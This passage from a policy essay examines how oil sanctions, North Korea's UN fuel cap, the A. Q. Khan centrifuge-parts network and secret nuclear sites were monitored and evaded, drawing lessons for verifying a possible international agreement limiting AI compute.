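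The sanctioning states have also had reasons not to enforce the sanctions fully. In the economic model of Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, hidden shipping keeps the world oil price almost unchanged when sanctions tighten, while strict enforcement would raise it significantly. They suggest this may help explain why governments have not enforced the sanctions harder. FDD (2024), a Washington think tank that favours tougher sanctions, agrees that the Biden administration may have feared higher prices, but argues that other producers had enough spare capacity to replace Iran's exports. Western countries also still buy some Russian oil indirectly. In October 2026 they imported €1.6 billion of fuel and other products from refineries in India, Turkey and Brunei that use Russian crude, according to Wickenden.

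Oil sanctions have met Nitze's standard for timely warning but not for denying the violator its benefit. Acting late still helps with oil, because the buyer burns each cargo and needs another. Smuggled chips keep working for years after a single delivery and, unlike tankers, don't have to return every few weeks to a known terminal where someone can photograph them.

### Sanctions on individual ships

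There is some evidence that sanctioning a ship keeps it out of the trade for a while. Vortexa's *Special Sanctions Report* (2026) finds that only about 35% of the tankers sanctioned over Iranian oil in 2025 began new activity within a month. Sanctions may have delayed the other 65%, but many of those tankers may just have been between cargoes, since a return voyage between Iran and China often takes longer than a month. A fair test would compare the sanctioned tankers with similar unsanctioned ones.

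Sanctions on ships have had at most a small effect on total exports. Kpler reports that Iranian deliveries to China fell 7% in 2025. Other pressures may have caused part of that fall, and the year's ship sanctions could have reduced deliveries by more than 7% only if exports would otherwise have grown. Vortexa also finds that sanctioned tankers are carrying a growing share of Iran's exports. Such tankers already carry most of Russia's oil exports.

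Pressure on the shadow fleet has pushed it away from false flags, which claim a registration the ship does not have, and toward the Russian flag. Wickenden counts 40 falsely flagged ships at the end of October 2026, down from 112 a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of the fleet's oil on Russian-flagged tankers rose from 6% to 47%. A Russian-flagged tanker is easy to identify, but stopping it means confronting Russia directly. European states now inspect and board shadow tankers on the route from the Baltic to the Atlantic, and Russian warships have begun to escort the tankers.

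## The cap on North Korea's fuel imports

A compute agreement would probably let each side keep some chips, so inspectors would have to check a total. Most sanctions ban a trade outright, but the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)*, adopted that December after a North Korean missile test, limits the quantity. It lets North Korea import up to 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum products, such as diesel and kerosene, each calendar year. Suppliers must report what they deliver, and the Council told a UN Panel of Experts to monitor how well states complied.

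Every 30 days, suppliers must report their sales to a sanctions committee and name all the parties to each sale. The committee has the same fifteen members as the Security Council and decides by consensus. Its secretary adds up the reports and warns all UN members when the total reaches 75%, 90% and 95% of the cap. At 95%, the secretary also orders them to stop all deliveries until the next year. Nobody measures the fuel as it arrives, so the official total includes only what suppliers choose to declare.

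The cap on oil products was severe. In September 2017 the United States estimated that North Korea imported about 8.5 million barrels of crude oil and oil products a year, according to BloombergQuint's *Sanctions to Cut North Korea Fuel Imports as Crude Keeps Flowing* (2017). Crude is capped separately at 4 million barrels. If North Korea was importing about that much crude, it was also importing about 4.5 million barrels of products, and the new limit would have cut those by almost 90%.

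### Estimating fuel from tanker visits

North Korean tankers collect much of their fuel from foreign ships at sea and rarely broadcast their positions. The United States and its allies therefore counted tanker visits to North Korean ports, using satellite images to document many of them. They estimated the barrels delivered on each visit by multiplying the ship's deadweight tonnage (the weight it can carry), the share of that weight assumed to be fuel, and the number of barrels in a ton.

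The tanker *Yu Son* has a deadweight of 3,398 tons. At 7.7 barrels a ton, it delivers about 23,500 barrels per visit when 90% loaded and about 8,700 when one-third loaded.

In July 2018 the United States gave the Panel a list of 89 visits between January and May, which the UN Panel of Experts (2019) printed in its annual report. In October 2022 a group of 52 states sent the committee a similar list of 45 visits between January and August, reproduced by the UN Panel of Experts (2023). Each list came with three loading scenarios. The same arithmetic fills in the others:

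| Assumed loading | 89 visits, January to May 2018 | 45 visits, January to August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 456,000 barrels | 264,000 barrels |
| One-third | 507,000 | 293,000 |
| 50% | 760,000 | 440,000 |
| 60% | 912,000 | 528,000 |
| 90% | 1,368,000 | 792,000 |
| Loading needed to reach the cap | 33% | 57% |

The American claim that even one-third loading broke the cap in 2018 was true by a margin of only 1.3%. It also depended on the conversion rate. The 2022 list used 7.5 barrels a ton, and at that rate the one-third scenario for 2018 comes to 493,000 barrels, just under the cap. (China had reported deliveries of 5,920 tons for the same months, which would push the total back over.)

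The 52 states argued that the tankers would return nearly full, because fuel was scarce and each trip was costly and risked interception. The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, thought crews probably stopped short of full capacity, because pumping fuel between ships at sea is dangerous. It expected foreign tankers that sailed straight into port to carry fuller loads. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither provides an estimate of how full the tankers were. The United States supplied images of three tankers that it described as fully loaded, but it chose them from 148 visits.

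The Panel had no data of its own that could settle how much fuel each ship had delivered, and it concluded in 2023 that only North Korea could confirm the amounts. A compute quota would have a similar weakness if the monitoring side had to rely on satellites. Observers might find an undeclared data centre and estimate its power supply, but the amount of training done there would depend on which chips were inside and how heavily they were used.

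The Panel also had firmer evidence, including a documented transfer in October 2018 of 57,623 barrels, worth $5.7 million, to the *Yuk Tung*, a tanker already under UN sanctions. That cargo was more than a tenth of the annual cap. The *Yuk Tung* had been broadcasting the registration number of another ship, which was anchored 7,000 miles away off West Africa when the deception began. The Panel could give an exact quantity because the sale had passed through a large commodity trader and several banks, none of which had noticed the fraud.

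In *Updated Estimates of Refined Product Supply and Demand in the DPRK*, von Hippel and Hayes (2020) estimated how much fuel North Korea's economy used. For 2018 and 2019, they found considerably more demand than official trade statistics and reports to the UN could account for. This supports the claim of large unreported imports without assuming how full the tankers were.

### Reported and estimated imports

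The table compares the fuel that suppliers reported with the estimates from tanker visits. The last column counts only unreported fuel, so it understates the excess.

| Year | Reported to the committee | Estimated from tanker visits | Excess as a share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China: about 45,000 barrels, January to May; Russia: more | 507,000 to 1.37 million, January to May | 1% to 174% |
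| 2019 | Russia: about 255,000, full year; China: about 44,000, January to May | About 1.5 to 4 million, January to October | Just under 200% to just under 700% |
| 2022 | China: 105,300, January to November | 264,000 to 792,000, January to August | None to 58% |

The Russian figure for 2019 comes from NK News' *Russia’s reported oil exports to North Korea rise in December*, and the Chinese figures for 2018 and 2019 come from The Korea Times' *China supplies 1,536 tons of refined oil* (2019). All three are converted from tons. The high estimate for 2019 is the American one, which The Korea Times (2020) reported as almost eight times the cap if the ships were fully laden. The low estimate assumes that the same ships were one-third full and that "fully laden" again meant 90% full. More foreign tankers delivered directly to North Korean ports that year, and they were larger than North Korea's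 own.

In 2022 the official total accounted for between 12% and 29% of the fuel, depending on how full the tankers were. These percentages slightly overstate the share that was reported, because the reports cover more months than the tanker count.

The other years look similar, though the figures are less complete. For 2020, the UN Panel of Experts (2020) relayed an estimate by 43 states that deliveries had far exceeded the cap by the end of May. NK News' *North Korea may have exceeded its yearly fuel cap* gave the number of shipments as 56 and said the cap might have been exceeded within a month. For 2021, China reported 91,900 barrels, or 18% of the cap, and Russia reported none, according to Asia News Network's *China says 91,900 barrels of oil, 18% of annual cap*. For 2023, 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), an analysis of the Panel's last report, says that North Korea had probably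 imported two or three times the cap by the end of September. That would be the sixth year in a row that imports exceeded the cap.

The cap may have reduced North Korea's fuel imports even though the country broke it every year. If imports continued at the same rate for the rest of 2023, North Korea received 1.3 to 2 million barrels that year, or 30 to 44% of the 4.5 million it may have bought annually before the cap. But by the upper estimate for 2019, imports had returned to their earlier level. North Korea closed its borders in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the later decline is hard to attribute to the sanctions.

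### Who decides that the cap is broken

On 6 July 2018 the United States told the Panel that North Korea had passed the cap and that sales must stop. Russia asked for clarification and said there were no grounds for suspending deliveries, because those reported were still below 500,000 barrels. In September the United States raised its count to 148 visits and provided images. Russia called this "fragmentary information" and asked for a full investigation by the Panel.

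Russia had some reason to ask for one. The United States stated in September that 148 fully laden tankers would have brought in almost six times the cap. But if the later tankers were the same size on average as those on the July list, 148 visits at 90% loading would come to about four and a half times the cap. Either the later tankers were much larger or the calculation had changed. The Panel wrote in its 2019 report that it lacked definitive evidence of a breach, although it had found that illegal transfers at sea were increasing.

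The United States and 25 other states estimated that North Korea had exceeded the 2019 cap within four months, according to the UN Panel of Experts (2019) midterm report. By 2022, 52 states were accusing North Korea of breaking the cap. They asked the committee to declare the cap broken and order an end to deliveries, but ten days later China and Russia each put the request on hold. China objected that the committee should not act on "estimation and assumption". The committee needed consensus, so either hold was enough to block the request.

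In 2022, Russia also argued that fuel exports to North Korea remained lawful. Under the resolution, states must stop selling fuel when the committee notifies them that deliveries have reached 95% of the cap, and the committee had sent no such notice. But the notice depends on reported deliveries, and a supplier who breaks the rules has good reason not to report them. If the committee does not count undeclared fuel, smuggling can never trigger the notice that would make further sales unlawful.

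Some violations can be identified without knowing the total. The resolution permits a delivery under the cap only if the supplier reports it, and an earlier resolution bans all transfers of goods at sea to or from North Korean ships. A single unreported transfer is therefore a violation whether the tanker was 30% or 90% full, and a good photograph of two ships side by side is strong evidence of it. The United States and its allies raised these violations too, but the order to stop deliveries depended on the total, which was the hardest thing to prove.

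A compute agreement could avoid that mistake by penalizing undeclared sites or shipments as well as breaches of the overall limit. MIRI's proposed ban on keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility would work this way, because an inspector who found such a cluster wouldn't need to know what it had computed to establish a violation.

### Months to detect, years without a response

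The first tanker visits on the American list were in January 2018, so the accusing side had its evidence about six months after the first violation. The lag was only one to four months if measured from when imports passed the cap, which happened in March if the tankers were 90% full and in the last days of May if they were one-third full.

According to the 2022 list, the delivery that broke the cap arrived on 15 May if loading was 90%, and on 21 August if it was 60%. The 52 states wrote to the committee on 21 October, five months after the first date and two months after the second.

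These detection lags are short if the accusers' evidence counts as proof. That evidence never met the committee's standard, and the order to stop deliveries had still not come when the Panel closed in 2024, almost six years after the first American complaint.

The committee could act quickly when its members agreed. On 30 March 2018 it imposed sanctions on 27 ships, mainly for transferring petroleum at sea, and it added three more that October. It had listed no others by early 2023. The Panel complained that tankers it had repeatedly documented in its reports were still not on the list.

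Sanctioning a ship didn't necessarily stop it either. At least nine tankers marked as already under sanctions on the July 2018 list appear again, with the same names and tonnages, among those that delivered fuel in 2022. The *Yu Son* made four of those deliveries. A ban on entering foreign ports has little effect on a North Korean tanker that loads at sea and unloads at home.

### After the veto

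The Security Council had to renew the Panel's mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal; thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. According to Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, the mandate ended on 30 April. The fuel cap and the duty to report deliveries stayed in force.

*Russia Shipping Oil to North Korea Above UN Mandated Levels* (Holland, 2024) reported an American official's claim that Russia had shipped more than 165,000 barrels to North Korea in March alone, a third of the yearly allowance. The official said Russian shipments had already pushed North Korea's imports over the cap for 2024. Russia had earlier claimed that it stopped all such supplies in October 2020.

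The official spoke anonymously, the day after the Panel ceased to exist. A year earlier, a claim like this could have gone to the Panel, which would have asked Russia for an explanation and published the exchange. Its reports ran to hundreds of pages and included ships' registration numbers, satellite images and replies from those accused.

In October 2024, eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. Its second, in October 2025, covered North Korean hacking and IT workers abroad. Russia and China are not members of the team.

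The new team can publish without Russian or Chinese consent, which should make its reports faster and blunter. The old Panel had eight experts, who in 2019 included a Russian, Dmitry Kiku, and a Chinese national, Jiahu Zong. Its members sometimes disagreed in footnotes, and their agreed findings were often cautious. But when a panel with Russian and Chinese members stated that tankers were supplying North Korea illegally, Moscow and Beijing could not easily dismiss the finding as American propaganda. The Panel's caution also protected the accused, as when it declined to endorse the American estimate for 2018.

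The veto's practical effect on enforcement was limited, since years of jointly signed reports had not persuaded Russia and China to enforce the cap. It mattered more to shipping registries, banks and governments in countries outside the dispute, which had been able to rely on a UN body's account of which ships to avoid. They now have to decide whether to trust a group made up entirely of states on one side.

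## The Khan network and the trade in centrifuge parts

From 1976 to 2003, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, and a loose group of foreign suppliers traded in equipment for enriching uranium. They bought it first for Pakistan's bomb programme and later sold it to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Unlike a tanker full of diesel, their cargoes looked like ordinary engineering goods. Intelligence services still learned of much of the trade years before any government stopped it.

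### Centrifuges and their parts

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. A gas centrifuge separates the two with a hollow cylinder, or rotor, that spins a uranium gas at about twice the speed of sound. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and the operator draws off gas that is a little richer in uranium-235 and feeds it to the next machine. Even a basic design can reach weapons grade in 30 to 40 such steps. But each machine handles so little gas that a plant needs hundreds or thousands of them, linked in groups called cascades.

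Many centrifuge parts are dual-use, meaning that they or their materials also have civilian uses. Manufacturers use high-strength aluminium, magnets and vacuum pumps in many other products. An inverter, which controls the speed of an electric motor, can drive textile machines or centrifuges, and a customs officer who inspects one may have no way to tell which it is for.

### The export lists

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, restricts exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making enriched uranium or plutonium. Members may supply such equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can monitor the material involved. The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared". According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), fifteen supplier states began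 meeting in 1971 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on what it meant. In 1974 the group, known as the Zangger Committee, published a "trigger list" of goods whose export would require IAEA inspections. The committee's decisions were not legally binding, so each member had to write them into its own law. A second body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published a similar list in 1978.

Both lists covered only specifically nuclear goods, and the suppliers were slow to extend them. The Zangger Committee added detail on centrifuges in 1984, eight years after Khan started buying. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not agree on dual-use controls until 1992, when it had 27 participating countries, according to Hansard (1992), the record of the British parliament. The new list had about 65 items, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. Suppliers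 also agreed in principle that shipping components separately should not defeat the controls, but letters published by the IAEA after the 1992 revision show that they were still looking for "a workable definition for component parts".

### Buying for Pakistan

In 1972 Khan joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with copied centrifuge designs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005). The next year, Pakistani embassies in Europe began placing orders with companies associated with Urenco.

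In 1978 British officials discovered that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters from the British operations of an American firm, Emerson Electric. NonPro Archive's *Pages 171-180 from FCO 372113* (2023), a summary of a British government file, records that inverters were not then under export control. Officials took some months to act and were too late to stop one shipment, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. In November Britain banned the exports and asked other suppliers to do the same.

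The same month, the United States sent the first of about 300 démarches (formal diplomatic approaches) it would make over three years. Most asked a government to stop a sale that its existing obligations did not clearly cover. Some governments were reluctant. A West German diplomat was confident that his country's controls were "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought significant amounts of dual-use technology there.

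### Selling to Iran, North Korea and Libya

Khan began supplying Iran in 1987 and remained its main nuclear supplier for at least a decade. In the mid-1990s, Iran paid about $3 million in cash for two containers of used centrifuge units, which were shipped through Dubai. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, took these details from a Malaysian police report on Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman who ran the network's base in Dubai.

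By late 1998 American intelligence had evidence that Khan was trading enrichment technology to North Korea for missiles. The quantities are poorly documented. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president at the time of Khan's downfall, wrote in his memoirs that Khan had sent nearly two dozen centrifuges.

The Libyan sales are much better documented, because Libya opened its records and sites to inspectors after giving up its programme. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that Khan offered centrifuge technology in January 1984, but Libya thought the project too demanding. Between 1989 and 1991 Libya bought design information and felt it had overpaid. It went back to Khan in 1995, and by 1997 he had agreed to supply a complete bomb-making factory for about $100 million.

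Libya bought two models, which the IAEA calls the L-1 and the more advanced L-2.

| | What Libya received | What it lacked at the end of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 centrifuges | 20 assembled machines and parts for 200 more | A complete cascade |
| L-2 centrifuges (10,000 ordered) | Two samples in 2000, and large quantities of parts from December 2002 | All the rotating parts |
| Uranium gas | About 2 tonnes, in 2000 and 2001 | A way to make more |
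| Gas-handling equipment | Part of the order | At least one consignment |
| Bomb design | Drawings and notes, in late 2001 or early 2002 | The ability to make the components |

Libya also had a precision machine workshop, where it may have meant to make some of the missing parts. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* explains that one of the two L-2 samples could not have enriched uranium because it lacked the coating that protects it from the gas.

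A centrifuge has roughly 100 different components, so the L-2 order came to about a million parts. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) found that the network had obtained bases, motors, magnets and inverters through separate foreign suppliers. The agency eventually traced the trade to companies and individuals in 13 countries. Five of those countries (Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) still did not belong to the Zangger Committee in 2026.

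For example, Tahir hired a Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, to machine the aluminium parts, and a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, supervised production. The metal came through Bikar Metal Asia, a Singaporean subsidiary of a German supplier, which had bought it from dealers in Europe and Russia. Scomi's officials said they had not known the parts were for Libya or a nuclear programme. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* shows that the parties corresponded fairly openly and that some of the goods were on the dual-use lists by then, so listing them had not made them hard to buy.

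Splitting up the order hid its purpose, but it also meant one missing part could make the rest useless. Libya ended up with about 500 tons of equipment but no working L-2 plant. A buyer of smuggled AI servers faces much less of this risk, since each server works on its own.

### What governments knew and when they acted

| Recipient | Supply began | First known intelligence | First known action |
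|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1976 | 1978 | November 1978, British ban on inverter exports |
| Iran | 1987 | 1989, report to the CIA | None before 2003 |
| North Korea | By late 1998 | Late 1998 | January 1999, private American request to Pakistan |
| Libya | 1997 (first centrifuges) | April 2000 | October 2003, seizure of the *BBC China* |

The 1989 report said Khan was giving Iran centrifuge designs and parts. Robert Einhorn, who read about it when he joined the State Department's nonproliferation bureau in 1991, told the *Los Angeles Times* that officials knew Khan travelled a lot but assumed he was buying rather than selling. They thought Iran had turned to Russia instead. In the North Korean case, the US deputy secretary of state asked Pakistan's prime minister to end the trade, and the prime minister replied that it involved only conventional weapons.

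Intelligence on the network improved greatly around 2000, after Khan had begun using factories outside Pakistan, where the CIA and Britain's MI6 could watch more easily. By April 2000 British analysts thought Khan was supplying Libya, and by September they knew the network was mass-producing parts. In March 2002 they described its base in Dubai and its factory in Malaysia. By January 2003 they had concluded it was too dangerous to let Khan continue.

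In August 2003 MI6 received a tip about a shipment leaving Malaysia for Libya. American satellites followed it, and in October the authorities diverted the ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port and unloaded five crates of centrifuge parts. They missed another container of L-2 components on the same ship, according to Arms Control Today. Libya announced on 19 December that it was giving up its weapons programmes. Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004.

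### Why they waited

Part of the reason was Pakistan's value as an ally. Washington cut off aid in April 1979 over the enrichment programme, but it wanted Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and sent Pakistan $600 million a year through the 1980s. Even before the invasion, the Carter administration had begun to decide that it would respond toughly only to a nuclear test, according to *Maintain Impediments*, a historical paper on its policy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help again.

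The intelligence agencies had their own reasons for waiting. Acting on an intercepted message could reveal how they had obtained it, and a former officer said the National Security Agency might have lost a collection system worth millions of dollars as a result. The agencies also wanted to find the whole network before closing any of it. Einhorn said that the United States could have stopped the parts it knew about "at any time", but that officials chose to keep watching so that they could eliminate all of it later.

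Waiting gave Libya time to get the bomb design, which arrived at least 18 months after American and British intelligence had identified the country as a suspected customer. Most of the L-2 parts also arrived after that identification. It is unclear whether the intelligence agencies knew about the design before Libya handed it over. In the summer of 2002 members of the network realised that they were under surveillance and started shredding papers and deleting emails, so investigators may never identify all the network's customers.

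American aircraft and ships could take the equipment away, but nobody can be sure of having recovered every copy of the designs. The IAEA found that the network had stored much of its sensitive information electronically, including information on nuclear weapon design.

Officials who defended the wait said it had produced the evidence needed to disarm Libya and shut down Khan. They said the *BBC China* seizure finally persuaded the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, to disarm. That may be true, but his son had approached MI6 in March 2003, seven months before the seizure, and Libya wanted relief from economic sanctions. The talks therefore began for other reasons, though the seizure may explain why they succeeded.

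The case for waiting is fairly strong for Libya between 2000 and 2003, since Libya never enriched uranium and surrendered what it had bought. It is much weaker for Iran, which kept the centrifuge technology and used it at Natanz. In Iran's case, the 1989 report seems to have led to neither a plan to act nor a serious effort to find out more.

### The suppliers in court

Courts were slow to deal with the network and mostly lenient. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 for writing two letters that sought classified information, but the conviction was overturned because he had never received a proper summons. Pakistan pardoned him immediately after he confessed, put him under house arrest and refused to let foreign investigators question him.

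Several of his suppliers did face trial. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer living in South Africa, pleaded guilty there in 2007 and received a suspended sentence. In 2008 a German court sentenced Gotthard Lerch, another engineer, to five and a half years in prison. In 2012 a Swiss court convicted Urs Tinner, his brother and their father, but none of them had to return to prison, partly because the brothers had already spent years in custody. These verdicts came four to nine years after the *BBC China* seizure, too late to affect the deliveries.

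### Did the embargo slow anyone down?

The strongest evidence that it did comes from the campaign against Pakistan's purchases. Williamson (1981), in *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan*, estimated that the démarches had delayed the enrichment programme by about two years. Pakistan had been buying for only five years, so that was a substantial delay. He gave specific examples:

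- France stopped a firm from shipping 9,000 of the 10,000 bellows that Pakistan had ordered. These flexible joints connect the sections of a long rotor and help it accelerate without shaking itself apart.
- Switzerland seized about 500 rotors, the first shipment of an order for roughly 6,500.
- Pakistan had to buy through front organisations in several regions, which delayed critical parts and made them substantially more expensive.

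Williamson worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had initiated nearly all the démarches, so he was assessing his own agency's work. He also listed only orders that intelligence had found, and a 90% success rate against one known order can't show how the controls performed against orders that nobody noticed. But his memo was a secret contribution to an intelligence study, not a public defence of the policy, and he admitted where the controls had done little. For example, they had not seriously impeded Pakistan's purchases of equipment for making uranium gas.

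Other officials were less hopeful. In December 1978 the CIA warned that the best efforts so far had not been enough and that Pakistan might still get the main parts it lacked. The Carter administration recognised that export controls could not do enough to disrupt the purchases, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*. Pakistan later enriched enough uranium for weapons and tested its first bombs in May 1998.

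Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, makes a broader case against relying on such controls, arguing that nearly any state can now build a basic 1960s-design centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that of the 21 centrifuge programmes he studied, only Libya's and possibly Iraq's were apparently held back by their own institutions. On this view, Libya failed mainly because it could not manage a research programme. It had worked with a foreign expert from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing a working centrifuge.

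Kemp's argument is convincing about whether a state can eventually succeed, but an embargo could still cause some delay by restricting imports that save time. He accepts that technical barriers can make a badly run programme's problems worse. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* recounts an early study by Union Carbide for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a centrifuge plant in secret, but would need foreign help to do it quickly.

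The embargo on Pakistan also did harm that Williamson could not have foreseen in 1981. It was partly meant to force Pakistan to make parts itself, but it led Khan's buyers to become skilled at hiding their purchases. Khan later sold old centrifuges from Pakistan's stock and used many of the same suppliers to serve Iran and Libya.

The trade in centrifuge parts continued after Khan's network ended. Pressure transducers measure gas pressure in a cascade, and the United States strictly controls their export. NTI's *New article and story map detail state-sponsored nuclear dual-use trafficking* describes how some got from Massachusetts to Iran's enrichment plant. By early 2005 European investigators had again found people from the network buying for Pakistan, and had recently stopped a shipment of high-strength aluminium. C4ADS's *Trick of the Trade* (2020) reported that the nuclear procurement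 networks of both Pakistan and India were larger than earlier studies had documented.

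## Hidden nuclear sites and how long they stayed hidden

A state that has bought centrifuge parts, from Khan or anyone else, needs a building to run them in, and several states have built one in secret. Most of them had agreed to declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and let its inspectors check, so these cases are closer to cheating on a compute agreement than any evasion of an export ban is.

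### How much, and how soon

The IAEA designs its checks, called safeguards, around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which it defines as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, after manufacturing losses. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) containing 25 kg of uranium-235. For low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment first, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) reports that critics think these amounts are too high and that a bomb might need only between half and an eighth as much.

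How quickly inspectors should notice a loss depends on how long a state would need to turn the missing material into metal bomb components. This table lists the targets the IAEA published in 2001 for states where it had not ruled out hidden facilities. Baker gives the same three intervals for more recent inspections.

| Missing material | Time to make bomb components | Target for noticing |
|---|---|---|
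| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in compounds such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The reasoning is close to Nitze's, since the aim is to raise the alarm while there is still time to act. But the target for metal is too slow to guarantee that. A state could finish its components in ten days, and inspectors could notice the loss almost three weeks later and still meet their target. The conversion times leave out transport and the final assembly of the bomb, which allow a little more time to act.

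Inspectors can detect missing material without checking every container. If an operator has secretly emptied ten of a plant's 100 sealed containers, an inspector who opens 20 at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The IAEA aims for about that chance of detection with its most sensitive material. But inspectors need a complete list of containers to sample from, so this method can't find material in a building that the state has never mentioned.

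### Inspecting only what states declared

Secret facilities were the main weakness of safeguards for two decades. Under the standard agreement, which the IAEA began using in the early 1970s, a state listed its nuclear material and inspectors checked the list. According to Baker, the agreement was for verifying material at known facilities and gave inspectors no real means of finding secret ones.

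Iraq exploited this gap in the 1980s. Inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in order. Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium in other buildings there, which the inspectors did not visit.

The system has worked well at declared facilities. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under the standard agreement. Iraq came close after invading Kuwait in August 1990, when it prepared to take highly enriched uranium out of its inspected reactor fuel and quickly build a bomb, but the Gulf War interrupted the plan. The good record at declared sites is presumably one reason states that wanted a bomb tended to pursue one at undeclared sites.

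### Five hidden sites

"Exposure" in this table means the point at which a foreign government or the public had good evidence of what a site was for.

| Site | Work began | First suspicion | Exposure | State when exposed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | 1982 | Late 1980s, over centrifuge purchases | June and July 1991 | A few machines working at the main plant | A defector, then inspectors with post-war powers |
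| Natanz, Iran | 2000 or 2001 | Before August 2002; date not public | August 2002 | Pilot plant partly equipped, main halls empty | An Iranian exile group |
| Fordow, Iran | Between 2002 and 2004 | By about 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | Tunnels well advanced, no centrifuges | American, British and French intelligence |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | 2005 or 2006 | Spring 2007 | Nearly complete, no fuel | Photographs that Israel obtained |
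| Yongbyon enrichment hall, North Korea | April 2009, by North Korea's account | Late 1998, of an enrichment programme | November 2010 | About 2,000 centrifuges, reportedly running | North Korea showed it to visitors |

Iraq enriched uranium mainly with calutrons, which Western analysts had stopped looking for. These machines use large magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions, so that the lighter ions land apart from the heavier ones. The United States had used them during the Second World War and then dropped them as inefficient. Intelligence agencies were instead watching Iraq's attempts to buy centrifuge parts. After the Gulf War a defector described the calutrons, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The inspectors had the right to go almost anywhere only because Iraq had just lost the war.

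From above, Syria's reactor at Al Kibar looked like a plain square building in the desert. Extra walls and a false roof hid its distinctive outline, and it had no cooling tower. American analysts had noticed the building by 2006 but could not identify it until 2007, when Israel obtained photographs taken inside.

The North Korean hall was in a known building at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched nuclear sites. Outsiders had seen the building many times, but there is no public sign that they knew what was in it. North Korea then invited in three visitors from Stanford University, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

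Routine inspection found none of the five.

### How long they stayed hidden

The detection lag depends a lot on whether it is counted from the start of research or the start of construction. A secret programme can run for years in laboratories before work on a plant begins.

| Site | From first known work to exposure | From work on the plant itself | Enough material for a bomb by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
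| Iraq | 9 years | About 4 years | No |
| Natanz | 1 to 2 years | 1 to 2 years | No |
| Fordow | 5 to 7 years | 3 years, from a restart in 2006 | No |
| Al Kibar | 6 years | 6 years | No |
| Yongbyon hall | At least 12 years | 19 months | Unknown |

The median lag is about six years by the first measure and about three by the second. Both are far longer than the one month the IAEA allows itself to detect a loss of plutonium, although the comparison is a little unfair because a plant under construction has not made anything yet.

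Four of the five sites came to light before they had made enough material for a bomb. Iraq's calutrons had produced only small amounts of low-enriched uranium. Al Kibar was the narrowest escape, since the reactor needed little more than fuel. At Yongbyon, the North Koreans told their visitors that the hall was making low-enriched uranium for a power reactor. But they had equipped it so quickly and so well that they had probably practised elsewhere, and a second plant could have been making bomb material without anyone outside knowing. (North Korea already had plutonium bombs by then.)

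Nitze's test requires an effective response as well as early detection. Israel bombed Al Kibar about six months after it obtained the photographs, and inspectors destroyed Iraq's equipment. By contrast, Iran began enriching uranium at Natanz in 2006 and at Fordow in 2011, under IAEA monitoring. Sanctions and then the 2015 nuclear deal restricted the work for a while, but both plants were still operating when Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025, almost 23 years after the exile group's announcement. North Korea kept and enlarged its hall.

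The rules on declarations also affect how early a secret plant becomes a violation. Iran could argue that building Natanz in secret broke no rule, because the original rule, as the IAEA describes it, required a state to hand over design information about a new plant normally no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A tighter version requires the information as soon as the state decides to build, which makes a secret building site a violation years before the plant could enrich anything. Iran stopped applying the tighter rule in February 2021. Among states with significant nuclear activities under a standard safeguards agreement, only Iran doesn't apply it.

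### The sites nobody has found

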